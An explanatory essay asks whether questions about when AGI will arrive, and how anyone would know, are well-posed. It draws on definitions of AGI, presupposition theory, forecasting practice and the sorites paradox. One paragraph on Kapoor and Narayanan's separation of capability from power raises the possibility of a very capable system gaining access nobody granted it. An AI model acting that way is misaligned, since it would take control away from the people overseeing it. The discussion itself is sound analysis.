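# Is "When will AGI arrive, and how would we know?" a well-posed question?

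## What the question assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. According to Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* on jasmi.news, the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term in 2002. Goertzel wanted to distinguish this ambition from "narrow" AI, programs that do a single job, such as playing backgammon. The leading AI laboratories now treat AGI as their goal, and in September 2026 industry leaders said it had arrived. Most people encounter the subject as two questions: when will AGI arrive, and how would we know?

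Some people reply to the question that no research now under way leads to AGI, others that AI improves gradually and will never "arrive" on any particular day. Both replies object to the question itself. A question is well-posed if its assumptions hold and its terms are clear enough to fix what would count as a right answer, whether or not anyone knows that answer yet. It therefore helps to start with what people mean by "AGI", and then turn to what they assume when they ask about its arrival.

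### Three kinds of definition

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued there in 2025 that the many definitions of AGI fall into three groups, based on its effects on the world, its inner workings, or its performance on tests.

In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI by its effects, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such AI would matter a great deal, but object that the definition describes the state of the world at least as much as it describes a machine. For example, they expect that society will never let an AI run large experiments on people by itself. If so, no AI will do everything a medical researcher does, however capable it becomes. The same system could therefore count as AGI in one country and not in another, depending on whether it was allowed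 to do the work.

Goertzel's definition of AGI requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", along with the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Self-understanding is internal to the machine and very hard to check, so researchers use behaviour as a proxy. The best-known attempt is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Kapoor and Narayanan object that engineers always find a way to build something that passes such a test without the humanlike inner workings that the testers hoped to detect.

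Most definitions avoid this problem by relying on test performance alone. The forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. An exam gives a clear result, but developers can train systems for it, and a system can do very well on it and still be of little use at work.

These differences affect whether existing systems count as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the family that measures task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, including one that measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and the economic family was inconclusive for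 lack of evidence that AI was replacing workers. A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exact tally deserves little weight. The disagreement between families is harder to dismiss because each measures something different.

### What the two halves presuppose

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel held that a question presupposes a statement if that statement has to be true for the question to have a true answer. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting happened. The questioner wants a yes or a no, which are the direct answers. "The meeting did not take place" is also a perfectly good reply, which philosophers call a corrective answer.

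*Presuppositions of Questions and Commands* explains that a question inherits the presuppositions of its possible direct answers, so one can find what a question presupposes by comparing some of its direct answers. "AGI will arrive in 2029" and "AGI will arrive in 2071" both require that AGI will arrive and that its arrival has a date.

The question also presupposes that AGI will arrive on a single date. Similarly, "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one President that year. The same presupposition would be false for 1977, because Gerald Ford held the office until 20 January and Jimmy Carter held it afterwards. "When will AGI arrive?" could have a false presupposition either because AGI never arrives or because several dates qualify equally well.

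"How would we know?" adds the assumption that people could recognise the date, presumably at the time or soon after. But "would" makes the question hypothetical, so a person can sensibly ask it while doubting that AGI will ever come, just as astronomers can discuss how they would recognise a signal from another civilisation without supposing that one is on its way. The question still assumes that there is something definite to recognise.

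The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) sets out two main views of what happens when a presupposition is false. P. F. Strawson held that a sentence such as "The king of France is wise" is neither true nor false if France has no king. On this view, if AGI never arrives, a forecaster who says "The arrival of AGI will fall in 2035" has not made a mistake about the date, because there is no date. For Robert Stalnaker, presupposing is mainly something speakers do, by treating things as common ground with their listeners, and a false presupposition need not undermine what they say. His view seems to fit talk about AGI better. Two engineers who share a definition of AGI and a belief that it is coming can compare dates without trouble, but they run into difficulty when they put the same question to someone who shares neither.

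The assumption that AGI is coming is also easy to avoid. The question "Will AGI arrive by 2035?" can be answered "no", which is correct whether AGI comes in 2036 or never. Forecasters can get the same effect by assigning some probability to "never". However, rewording the question this way doesn't settle what would count as an arrival.

A question can be worth asking even if it rests on a false presupposition. Some philosophers hold that people should not inquire into questions that have no true answer. Arianna Falbo's *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused* calls that rule too strict. In Falbo's view, a question is wrong to pursue only if the inquirer could rationally be sure of learning nothing by pursuing it. Someone who tries to work out when AGI will arrive could still learn what machines can and can't do, even if there is no date to find.

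### Hard to answer, or badly posed?

"On what day did the last woolly mammoth die?" is a well-posed question because there was such a day, though probably nobody will ever know which it was. But even a complete record of every mammoth that ever lived wouldn't tell us on what day the woolly mammoth became a separate species. That change took many generations and no single birth completed it, so we would first have to decide what counts as the start of the species.

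One way to tell a hard question from a confused one is to ask whether more information would settle it. If two forecasters agree on a threshold for AGI but predict dates thirty years apart, later events can settle which of them was closer, so wide disagreement about dates doesn't prove that the question is confused. More information may not help when people agree on what a system did but disagree on whether to call it AGI. In 2023, a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to Aguilera Briones, the two sides of the argument that followed largely agreed about the model's behaviour but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence.

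Real disputes often mix disagreement about facts with differences in what people have in mind. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen was ready to call it AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement that would change little in practice. They disagreed partly about a matter of fact, how useful o3 would turn out to be. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that people were also thinking of different lines of work, some much easier to automate than others.

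Wording can move a forecast a long way even when the respondents are experts. In survey results that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. For the full automation of labour it was 2116. The two descriptions sound close to the same thing, and the answers lie 69 years apart. (Both dates come from before the advances of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what experts expect now.)

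### The clarity test

Forecasters and decision analysts can check a question's wording with the clarity test. Ronald Howard wrote in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that the test "makes sure we know what we are talking about". The person applying it imagines putting the question to a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but can't guess what people mean. The question passes if the clairvoyant can answer at once and fails if the clairvoyant has to ask what a word means. Because the clairvoyant already knows everything that will happen, only the wording can make a question fail.

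In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) says a question passes the clairvoyance test when it resolves within a certain time and leaves little room for debate about who was right. Tetlock co-led the Good Judgment Project, a study that won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Forecasters treat the clairvoyance test as an ordinary working standard, though they don't always meet it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 96 per cent of the questions their automated system writes are verifiable and unambiguous, a higher share than on Metaculus.

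A clairvoyant who knew every test score, payroll and product launch for the next two centuries still couldn't answer "When will AGI arrive?" without asking what the questioner means. The question doesn't specify whether the machine must match average adults, professionals in each field or the best person alive. It also doesn't specify which tasks count, whether they include manual work, or how much time, money and help the machine may have. Aguilera Briones finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which looks like a definition, also leaves open which humans, which tasks and under what conditions. "Arrive" is unclear too, because the first successful run in a laboratory, the public release and general use could be years apart.

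A forecast that fails the test benefits the forecaster, because nobody can show it to be wrong. In *A Short Course in Superforecasting*, Tetlock describes pundits who have learned to say dramatic things without committing to a time frame or a likelihood. "AGI within a few years" is a similar forecast if AGI is left undefined.

By contrast, a question about profits can avoid this vagueness. According to a press report that Sun cites, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft treated AGI as reached when OpenAI had developed systems that can earn $100 billion in profits. The word "can" is still vague, because the clairvoyant knows what a system will earn but would have to ask what counts as being able to earn it. A more precise question is "On what date, if any, will OpenAI's published annual accounts first show total profits since its founding of at least $100 billion?" The clairvoyant could answer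 this by reading the accounts, and the words "if any" remove the assumption that the day will come.

The new question passes the test, but hardly anyone who wonders about AGI wants to know the answer. A company could earn the money from advertising without building AGI, or build a machine that outthinks everybody and give it away. Tetlock describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. His example is the yield on Spanish bonds, which is easy to look up but tells you little about whether the eurozone will survive. He suggests asking a cluster of small, checkable questions that together bear on the big one. He also suggests asking what a panel of experts will say on a given date, which makes the question clear without anyone having to define the disputed word.

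Alan Turing had already rejected something close to the panel in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with the question "Can machines think?" and remarked that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words, one would have to look for it in an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with whether a machine could pass for a person in a game of imitation. People who want a stated threshold for AGI are also replacing the original question, and they face the same worry that the new one may not be what anyone was asking about.

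### Which assumption each objection attacks

The reply that no research leads to AGI challenges the assumption that AGI will come. An engineer whom Sun asked for a definition gave a version of this reply, saying that it was "like asking when aliens will land on earth". This is a corrective answer, like saying that the meeting never took place. But even if no current research leads to AGI, later research might, so the reply doesn't show that AGI will never come.

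The reply that progress is gradual doesn't challenge that assumption. It disputes the idea that AGI will arrive on a date people could recognise. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that its builders had reached their goal. They argue that no level of AI ability has any such special significance, so there is no arrival to date. They also argue that people could judge only in retrospect whether a system had been AGI, since its effects depend on what society does with it after release. This second argument is a weaker objection to asking "when", because historians could still settle on a date in hindsight. It matters more for "how would we know?", if the person asking hopes to know at the time.

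The philosopher Roy Sorensen distinguishes questions with too few right answers from questions with too few wrong ones, which fits these two replies rather well. A question with a false presupposition is the first kind, since none of its direct answers is true. If AGI isn't coming, every proposed date is wrong. If it is coming by small steps, many dates may each be right on some respectable definition, and somebody has to rule out the others to settle on one.

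## The view that no current research leads to AGI, so recognising it is not an issue

Some people who doubt that AGI is coming also conclude that there is no need to work out how anyone would recognise it. The engineer who responded to a request for a definition by talking about aliens landing on Earth came close to saying this. The reasoning goes as follows.

1. AGI would have to handle the full range of problems that people handle.
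2. Present AI systems can't do that, because they lack something that people have, or because people still do an essential part of the work for them.
3. Larger systems and more data won't supply what is missing.
4. No other research now under way will supply it either, so no current research leads to AGI.
5. Nobody needs to know how to recognise something that isn't on its way.

The first four steps together form a claim about AI research. Several researchers defend at least part of it in detail, though they disagree about what current research lacks. None of them argues directly for the last step.

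### Work that people do before the machine starts

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what is missing. Roitblat takes his standard from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, who predicted in 1958 that machines would eventually handle every kind of problem that people had applied their minds to. By this standard, an AGI needn't solve problems the way people do, but it must do all of the work itself, from working out what the problem is to checking the solution.

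Simon later distinguished well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. A well-structured problem has a set of possible states (including a start and a goal), a set of permitted moves, and a definite test of whether a proposed solution works. In chess, for example, the rules fix the starting position and the legal moves, and anyone can check whether a position is checkmate. Once programmers had described the game as a branching tree of moves and replies, a computer could search it.

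Ill-structured problems have none of this. Roitblat's example is climate change. Engineers could remove carbon from the atmosphere, or everyone could focus on emitting less. Venice could raise its buildings or put barriers at the entrance to the lagoon. Nobody has a list of permitted moves, and it may take a long time to find out whether a move helped. Much of the difficulty is deciding which problem to solve. Ordinary people face smaller problems like this every day, so Roitblat thinks it is fair to expect an AGI to handle them.

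Other problems look well-structured but become easy only when the solver sees them in a new way. Psychologists call these insight problems, and a famous one is the mutilated checkerboard. A checkerboard has 64 squares, 32 black and 32 red, and 32 dominoes will cover it if each domino covers two neighbouring squares. If someone cuts off two opposite corners, both red, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares?

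The obvious method is to try. Even a full board has more than 12 million coverings, so a person can't try all the possibilities, though a fast computer might. Failed attempts don't help much either, because a solver who places 30 dominoes will always have two squares left over that don't share an edge, and may think a slightly different arrangement would have worked.

No arrangement of 31 dominoes can cover the mutilated board. Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so each domino covers one black square and one red. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 of each, but the board has 32 black squares and 30 red. The same reasoning immediately settles the question for larger boards, whereas a computer that had tried every arrangement would have to start again.

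Placing more dominoes doesn't bring anyone gradually closer to the colour argument. Roitblat quotes Kaplan and Simon, who compared insight to hunting for a diamond in a huge, dark room. After groping about on the floor for a while, a person may decide to look for the light switch instead. Roitblat thinks an AI model can do either, but can't change from one to the other unless its designers have built in both. A language model can repeat the colour argument because people have written about it online, but he doesn't expect it to solve an insight problem that nobody has solved before. An original proof by a machine would count against this prediction if the proof depended on a new way of seeing the problem.

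Roitblat calls the part that people contribute "anthropogenic debt". He lists 17 things that people supply to a model that generates text, including the training data, the design of the network, the choice of problem and the wording of the prompt. The machine only adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by gradient descent, which means changing them in small steps that reduce the error. Roitblat compares this to a marathon runner who drives to within a few feet of the finishing line and then walks across.

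Roitblat gives the example of Bongard problems. Each one consists of six drawings that share a feature and six that lack it, and the solver has to say what the feature is, which could be almost anything visual. In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev trained a neural network on a million images made from 24 basic drawing units and got it to solve a version of these problems. The network saw five drawings from each group and chose which of two further drawings belonged with one of the groups. Roitblat credits most of the intelligence to Kharagorgiev, who had turned an open question into a multiple-choice one.

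The score of 17 to one is weaker evidence than it looks. Gradient descent can set billions of parameters, and counting each as a contribution would change the score greatly. People also rely on others' work. A chess player didn't invent chess, and most people who know the colour argument learned it from somebody else. The point is stronger if it is about people collectively. Together they invented chess, algebra and the colour argument, with nobody outside to set up the problems. Roitblat wants a general intelligence to be able to produce such things for itself, which few individual people have ever done.

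### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks machines lack an understanding of the physical world. In July 2026 he told a conference in Paris that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta after 12 years to start his own company, AMI Labs, with a reported $1 billion of funding. Both he and the companies he criticises have a commercial stake in the question.

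LeCun explains his reasons in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a senior Google executive. A language model learns by predicting words. It can't predict exactly which word comes next, but the number of words is limited, so it can give each one a probability. Video is much harder, because nobody knows how to spread probabilities over every possible next frame, and earlier frames don't contain enough information to predict all the details. LeCun thinks a machine has to learn which details to ignore, as physicists do when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature without tracking individual molecules.

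LeCun also thinks that machines need a "world model", which predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. A machine with a good world model could plan in an unfamiliar situation by searching for a series of actions that leads to the desired state. A pure language model does no such search. LeCun grants that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive kind of search. Meanwhile, developers pay experts to write example answers for training. These can't cover every question people might ask, so a system that seems brilliant can still fail on a basic one that its trainers didn't anticipate.

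At a lecture in April, LeCun called present systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested in it was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS".

LeCun often supports his case with a calculation, which he repeated in an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each roughly a word and about three bytes. That is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the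 eyes alone. He concludes that nobody will ever reach human-level AI by training only on text.

However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes and learns very little. Children born blind get none of this visual data and still grow up to reason as well as anyone else, using their other senses. The conclusion also applies only to models that learn from text alone, so it is not evidence against a model that also learns from pictures and video.

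LeCun rejects one line of current research in favour of another, which he is pursuing himself, so he doesn't hold that *no* current research leads to AGI. *AMI not AGI?*, a 2025 post on the blog Language Log, reproduces a summary of V-JEPA 2, an early system of the kind he recommends. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of video of robots. They used it to plan how robot arms would pick up objects and put them down in two laboratories where they had collected no data from the robots. This is a long way from AGI, but LeCun hopes that work of this kind will lead to human-level AI. He told Manyika that machines will without question match people in every domain some day, though a few conceptual breakthroughs have to come first.

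### The monkey and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that the steady improvement of AI systems, which people who expect AGI soon often cite, proved very little. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he wrote that AI researchers had always imagined themselves inching along a continuum with true AI at the end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

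In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, restates the fallacy as the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She points out that enthusiasts have made this kind of claim about one system after another, including the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In her view, people who see a machine do something amazing in one area tend to assume that the whole field has moved that much closer to general AI. She and Dreyfus both think these people overlook the obstacle of common sense.

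This is a good reply to anyone who treats each new success as proof that AGI is getting closer, but it doesn't show that AGI isn't getting closer. The comparison with the monkey works because everybody knows where the moon is and how far it is from the top of a tree, whereas nobody knows the equivalent for AGI. Roitblat regards building AGI as itself an ill-structured problem, with no list of moves that lead to it and no way to measure the distance left.

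Mitchell describes the perceptron, a simple neural network designed by Frank Rosenblatt, as a rudimentary precursor of the deep neural networks behind all the major AI advances of the 2010s. Yet a sceptic in 1970 could have cited it as an example of the monkey in the tree. In 1958 the *New York Times* had reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown that perceptrons could solve only a very limited range of problems.

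As Roitblat explains, researchers in the perceptron's day already knew that networks with several layers could solve harder problems, but they had no method for training them. Backpropagation later provided one, by correcting each parameter according to its share of the error. Nobody in 1970 could have worked out from the perceptron's record that one more idea would make it useful. This does not settle whether deep networks lead to AGI.

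### An attempted proof

A mathematical proof could show that a line of research won't lead to AGI without anyone having to pursue it. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have such a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a humanlike AI by machine learning, and they make the job as easy as they can. Ingenia has perfect data about what people do in different situations, can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and knows for certain that a suitable program exists.

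The target is also very low. For any situation *s*, suppose there is a set *B* of possible behaviours, of which a smaller set *Bₛ* are things that a person might actually do. If there are 100 possible behaviours and a person might do any of five, a program that chose at random would look human 5 per cent of the time. Ingenia only has to find a program *A*, within a fixed limit on its length, that does slightly better than chance:

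Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *n* measures how complex the situations are, and ε(*n*) is the margin over chance. The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the probability of success also shrinks no faster than that.

van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the time and data it takes would grow to astronomical amounts as situations approached real-world complexity. Their proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples of questions with yes-or-no answers, along with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. It sounds easy,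 but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, a label for problems that computer scientists believe no fast method can solve in general.

Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, let it produce a program, test that program on fresh examples and repeat this several times. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, because the promise rules out anything in between. If none did, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Nothing can do that, so no such method exists. van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

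The main reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), points out that van Rooij and colleagues change their assumptions about the data halfway through the argument. When they describe Ingenia's task, the data record how people behave. In the proof, the data can follow any pattern that a computer can efficiently generate examples of. But human behaviour has a great deal of structure; chess players, for instance, make legal moves. A method could learn from data with this structure and still fail on arbitrary data. The proof establishes that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

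Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to a different task. Suppose that Ingenia wants a program that labels the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection of images. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to do this, yet machines have been doing it since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. ImageNet became manageable because researchers used convolutional networks, whose design happens to suit natural images. A built-in tendency of this kind is called an inductive bias, and a proof that machines can't learn human behaviour would have to address the possibility that some inductive bias suits that too.

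One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm in their heads, so some of the data about them must be impossible to learn from. Guerzhoy doubts this because working memory is small. People do long calculations on paper, and a machine might learn much more easily if it could see the intermediate steps. He doesn't claim that AGI is feasible or that the proof can't be repaired. But his objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands, so the claim that no current research leads to AGI depends on evidence about what present methods can do.

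### From "no path" to "not an issue"

Even if the claim is true, anyone who says that a path doesn't lead to AGI must already have some idea of what AGI would be. Roitblat requires a machine that sets up its own problems. van Rooij and colleagues require one that behaves like a person. LeCun's standard is a machine with all the capabilities of a human being, though he dislikes the word "general" because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised. If it were general, he says in *Learning Abstractions*, a $30 gadget couldn't beat you at chess. Each of these standards is at least the beginning of an answer to "how would we know?", so anyone who relies on one can't also dismiss the question as empty.

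The same machine can also meet one standard and fail another. A system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work would be AGI by OpenAI's 2018 definition. But if it did this only on problems that people had set up for it, Roitblat would say that it wasn't AGI. If it worked in a way that no human would, it would fail the test that van Rooij and colleagues set for Dr Ingenia. "No current research leads to AGI" could therefore be true on one definition and false on another.

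If no current research leads to AGI, then anyone who announces in the near future that AGI has arrived will be wrong, and somebody will have to show that they are. Industry leaders made such an announcement in September 2026. Van Rooij and colleagues are sure that AGI isn't close, but they still give advice about recognising it. They call present AI systems "decoys" that seem human in casual tests but not in rigorous ones, and they tell anyone who finds an AI very humanlike that "you are not testing it critically enough".

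Even if current methods can't produce AGI, it doesn't follow that nothing ever will. Roitblat allows that AGI may be achievable with discoveries that nobody has made yet, though he adds that nobody may ever make them. At Brown, LeCun said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. He is therefore answering "when will AGI arrive?" with "not within five years", a forecast that people will be able to check in 2031.

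Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that no machine will ever achieve AGI, because human intelligence and its surroundings are "non-ergodic". In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5 per cent a round, so almost everyone who keeps playing loses nearly everything even though the average keeps growing.

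Landgrebe and Smith believe that human life is non-ergodic in a much more complicated way, so that past data can never adequately sample what a machine will face. They also think nobody could build the mathematical model that a computer would need to reproduce human intelligence. Yet they say that the brain is purely physical and copes with non-ergodic surroundings without preparation. If one physical system can do that, it isn't obvious why a machine would first need a complete model of a person or of the world. They also review flaws in AI benchmarks but concede that these don't prove their case.

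Even if they are right, "never" is an answer that a forecaster can use, by giving every date a probability of zero.

The last step of the argument fits especially badly with Roitblat's own account of insight. He says that insights are hard to predict and that people sometimes have trouble recognising one when it occurs. Progress may seem to have stalled until a discovery is made, and there may be no halfway stage at which an idea partly works. With the checkerboard, for example, someone watching the solver would see one failed arrangement after another and then a complete solution in a few lines. Once the necessary insights exist, Roitblat writes, general intelligence may be "only a small step" away.

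If AGI comes in this way, there will be little warning, and little time after the crucial discovery to decide what counts as AGI. Anyone who accepts Roitblat's account therefore has a reason to settle the criteria early. The account also makes it harder to be confident that no current research leads to AGI. If people can fail to recognise an important insight, somebody may already have published one.

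If no current research leads to AGI, then recognising it isn't urgent now, and a researcher who is sure of that premise can reasonably work on something else for the year. But someone who is only 90 per cent confident in it still thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that some current research does lead to AGI, which seems high enough to justify some work on how to recognise it.

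## The view that gradual progress leaves no date of arrival

A person can be sure that AGI is coming and still think it a mistake to ask when it will arrive. If each AI system is only slightly better than the one before, perhaps nobody will be able to identify the first AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan defended this view at length in their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay, and the head of OpenAI has said something very similar.

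### Why no level of ability stands out

Kapoor and Narayanan expect neither an unmistakable arrival of AGI nor sudden effects from it, though many people expect both. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, partly because the bomb's explosion was unmistakable and partly because its consequences were immediate. The bomb helped to end the Second World War quickly and then changed relations between the great powers.

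Kapoor and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a system with the same design as o3 but far more competent. It always finds the right web page, and it can download and run any code it needs. If someone asked it to play chess, it would download a chess engine and beat every human player, although language models by themselves are mediocre at the game. But it couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it. Kapoor and Narayanan think this system would arguably count as AGI, because it would outperform people at a wide variety of tasks, but would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks. Its developers could truthfully announce that they had met some definition of AGI, but meeting it would have very little effect.

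Even if AI improves gradually, a particular level could still matter, just as water warms gradually but boils at a definite temperature. So Kapoor and Narayanan also need to show that nothing abrupt happens when AI reaches about human level, and they consider the changes people expect at that point. One is a sudden transformation of the economy, which they rule out because new technology takes decades to spread. Another is that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. They reply that hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies that can't keep secrets on that scale. By their estimate, Chinese companies in 2025 were at most a year behind American ones.

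People also fear that beyond some level of ability, humans could no longer keep AI under control. Kapoor and Narayanan answer by separating capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it gets, from power, which is how much its surroundings let it change things. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" partly by capabilities such as proving unsolved theorems, and partly by powers such as ordering materials and directing experiments, which a system has only if people allow it. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people can withhold power from an AI however capable it becomes. This works only if a very capable system can't gain access that nobody gave it. They defend that assumption in a separate paper, partly by arguing that businesses have their own reasons not to use AI without oversight. The claim that no threshold matters depends on that defence.

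Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI that improves itself would speed up progress without limit, because research also depends on computing budgets and on data that people have to collect in the real world. But they admit that they could be wrong and that the consequences might include some sudden changes, so they want early-warning systems for self-improvement. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, since a machine might count as AGI without being close to able to take over AI research, or the other way round.

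Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed AGI's arrival in an interview at the company's DevDay conference on 1 October 2024 (Willison, 2024). According to the transcript in Latent Space's *DevDay 2024* (2024), Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, recalled the old idea that people would go to sleep one night in a world without AGI and wake up in a world with it. Altman said that things would feel blurry for a while. He expected a "smooth exponential", and thought that most people looking back "won't agree, like, when that milestone was hit". He had once considered the Turing test a very clear milestone, but said that there was a fuzzy period, and then nobody cared. He thought that an AI much better at AI research than the whole of OpenAI would feel like an important discontinuity, but added that it was probably still wrong to think about it that way.

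OpenAI was already trying to talk less about AGI as a single thing and had adopted five rough levels instead: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Altman was sure that its latest model had reached the level of reasoners. But five levels have four boundaries, and each can be as unclear as the one it replaces. By August 2025, he was telling CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is not a super ...* (2025). One of his reasons was that people sometimes define AGI by the share of the world's work it can do, and the nature of work keeps changing.

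Kapoor and Narayanan claim that people can identify AGI only in retrospect, because people care about AGI for the effects they expect it to have, and those effects depend on what society later does with the system. A definition, however, has to identify AGI by the properties of the system itself.

Historians could still date AGI in hindsight, just as they date the start of the Thirty Years' War to 1618, though nobody then could have known that such a war had begun. The argument also assumes that AGI is defined partly by its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three moments: when a system with a given ability first exists, when people put it to wide use, and when it begins to change society. Kapoor and Narayanan are concerned with the third. Someone who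 defines AGI by ability alone wants to know about the first, which testers might be able to identify at the time.

Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody will know whether a system can do most jobs until people have tried it in most jobs, because no laboratory can reproduce the messiness of real work. Sarma and colleagues agree that broad abilities may be hard to verify in a laboratory. If so, people may learn the date years late, but the problem would be a lack of evidence, as it is with the day the last mammoth died. Altman expects people to disagree even with hindsight, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the word "AGI".

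### The heap and the first day of AGI

Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases. A man 1.8 metres tall may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again won't settle which he is. Vague words lead to a puzzle usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives this version. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't make a heap, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Continuing this way, one can prove that a million grains don't make a heap. One can also start with a million grains, take them away one at a time, and prove that a single grain is a heap.

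The puzzle works with days as well as grains. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a one-day-old human being is a child, and anyone who is a child on one day is still a child on the next, so a person who is 36,500 days old is a child. The same reasoning applies to AGI:

1. On 1 January 1950, no machine was an AGI.
2. If no machine is an AGI on a given day, then none is an AGI on the next day, because a single day's progress is too small to make the difference.
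3. Therefore no machine will ever be an AGI.

Anyone who says that AGI can't arrive because every step is small is relying on this argument. Kapoor and Narayanan make a different claim, that no level of ability has special significance. The argument would also prove that no child ever becomes an adult, so something must be wrong with its second premise, and philosophers disagree about what. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) names three of the most popular theories: the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth. To compare them, suppose that AI improves steadily, and that everyone agrees there is no AGI before a certain stretch of 1,000 days and there is AGI after it.

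Epistemicists believe that vague words have sharp boundaries which nobody can find. For them, "When will AGI arrive?" has exactly one right answer, because one of the 1,000 days is the first day of AGI. Timothy Williamson, who defends this view, thinks that the way all speakers use a word fixes its boundary, but too intricately for anyone to trace. He also thinks that knowledge requires a margin for error, so to know that today's machine is an AGI, you would have to be safe from mistakes about machines almost exactly like it. On the first day of AGI, yesterday's machine is almost exactly like today's but isn't an AGI. Anyone who announces the arrival on that day is therefore right by luck, and nobody can know that AGI has arrived until the machines are well past the boundary. A forecaster could still give each of the 1,000 days a probability of about one in a thousand.

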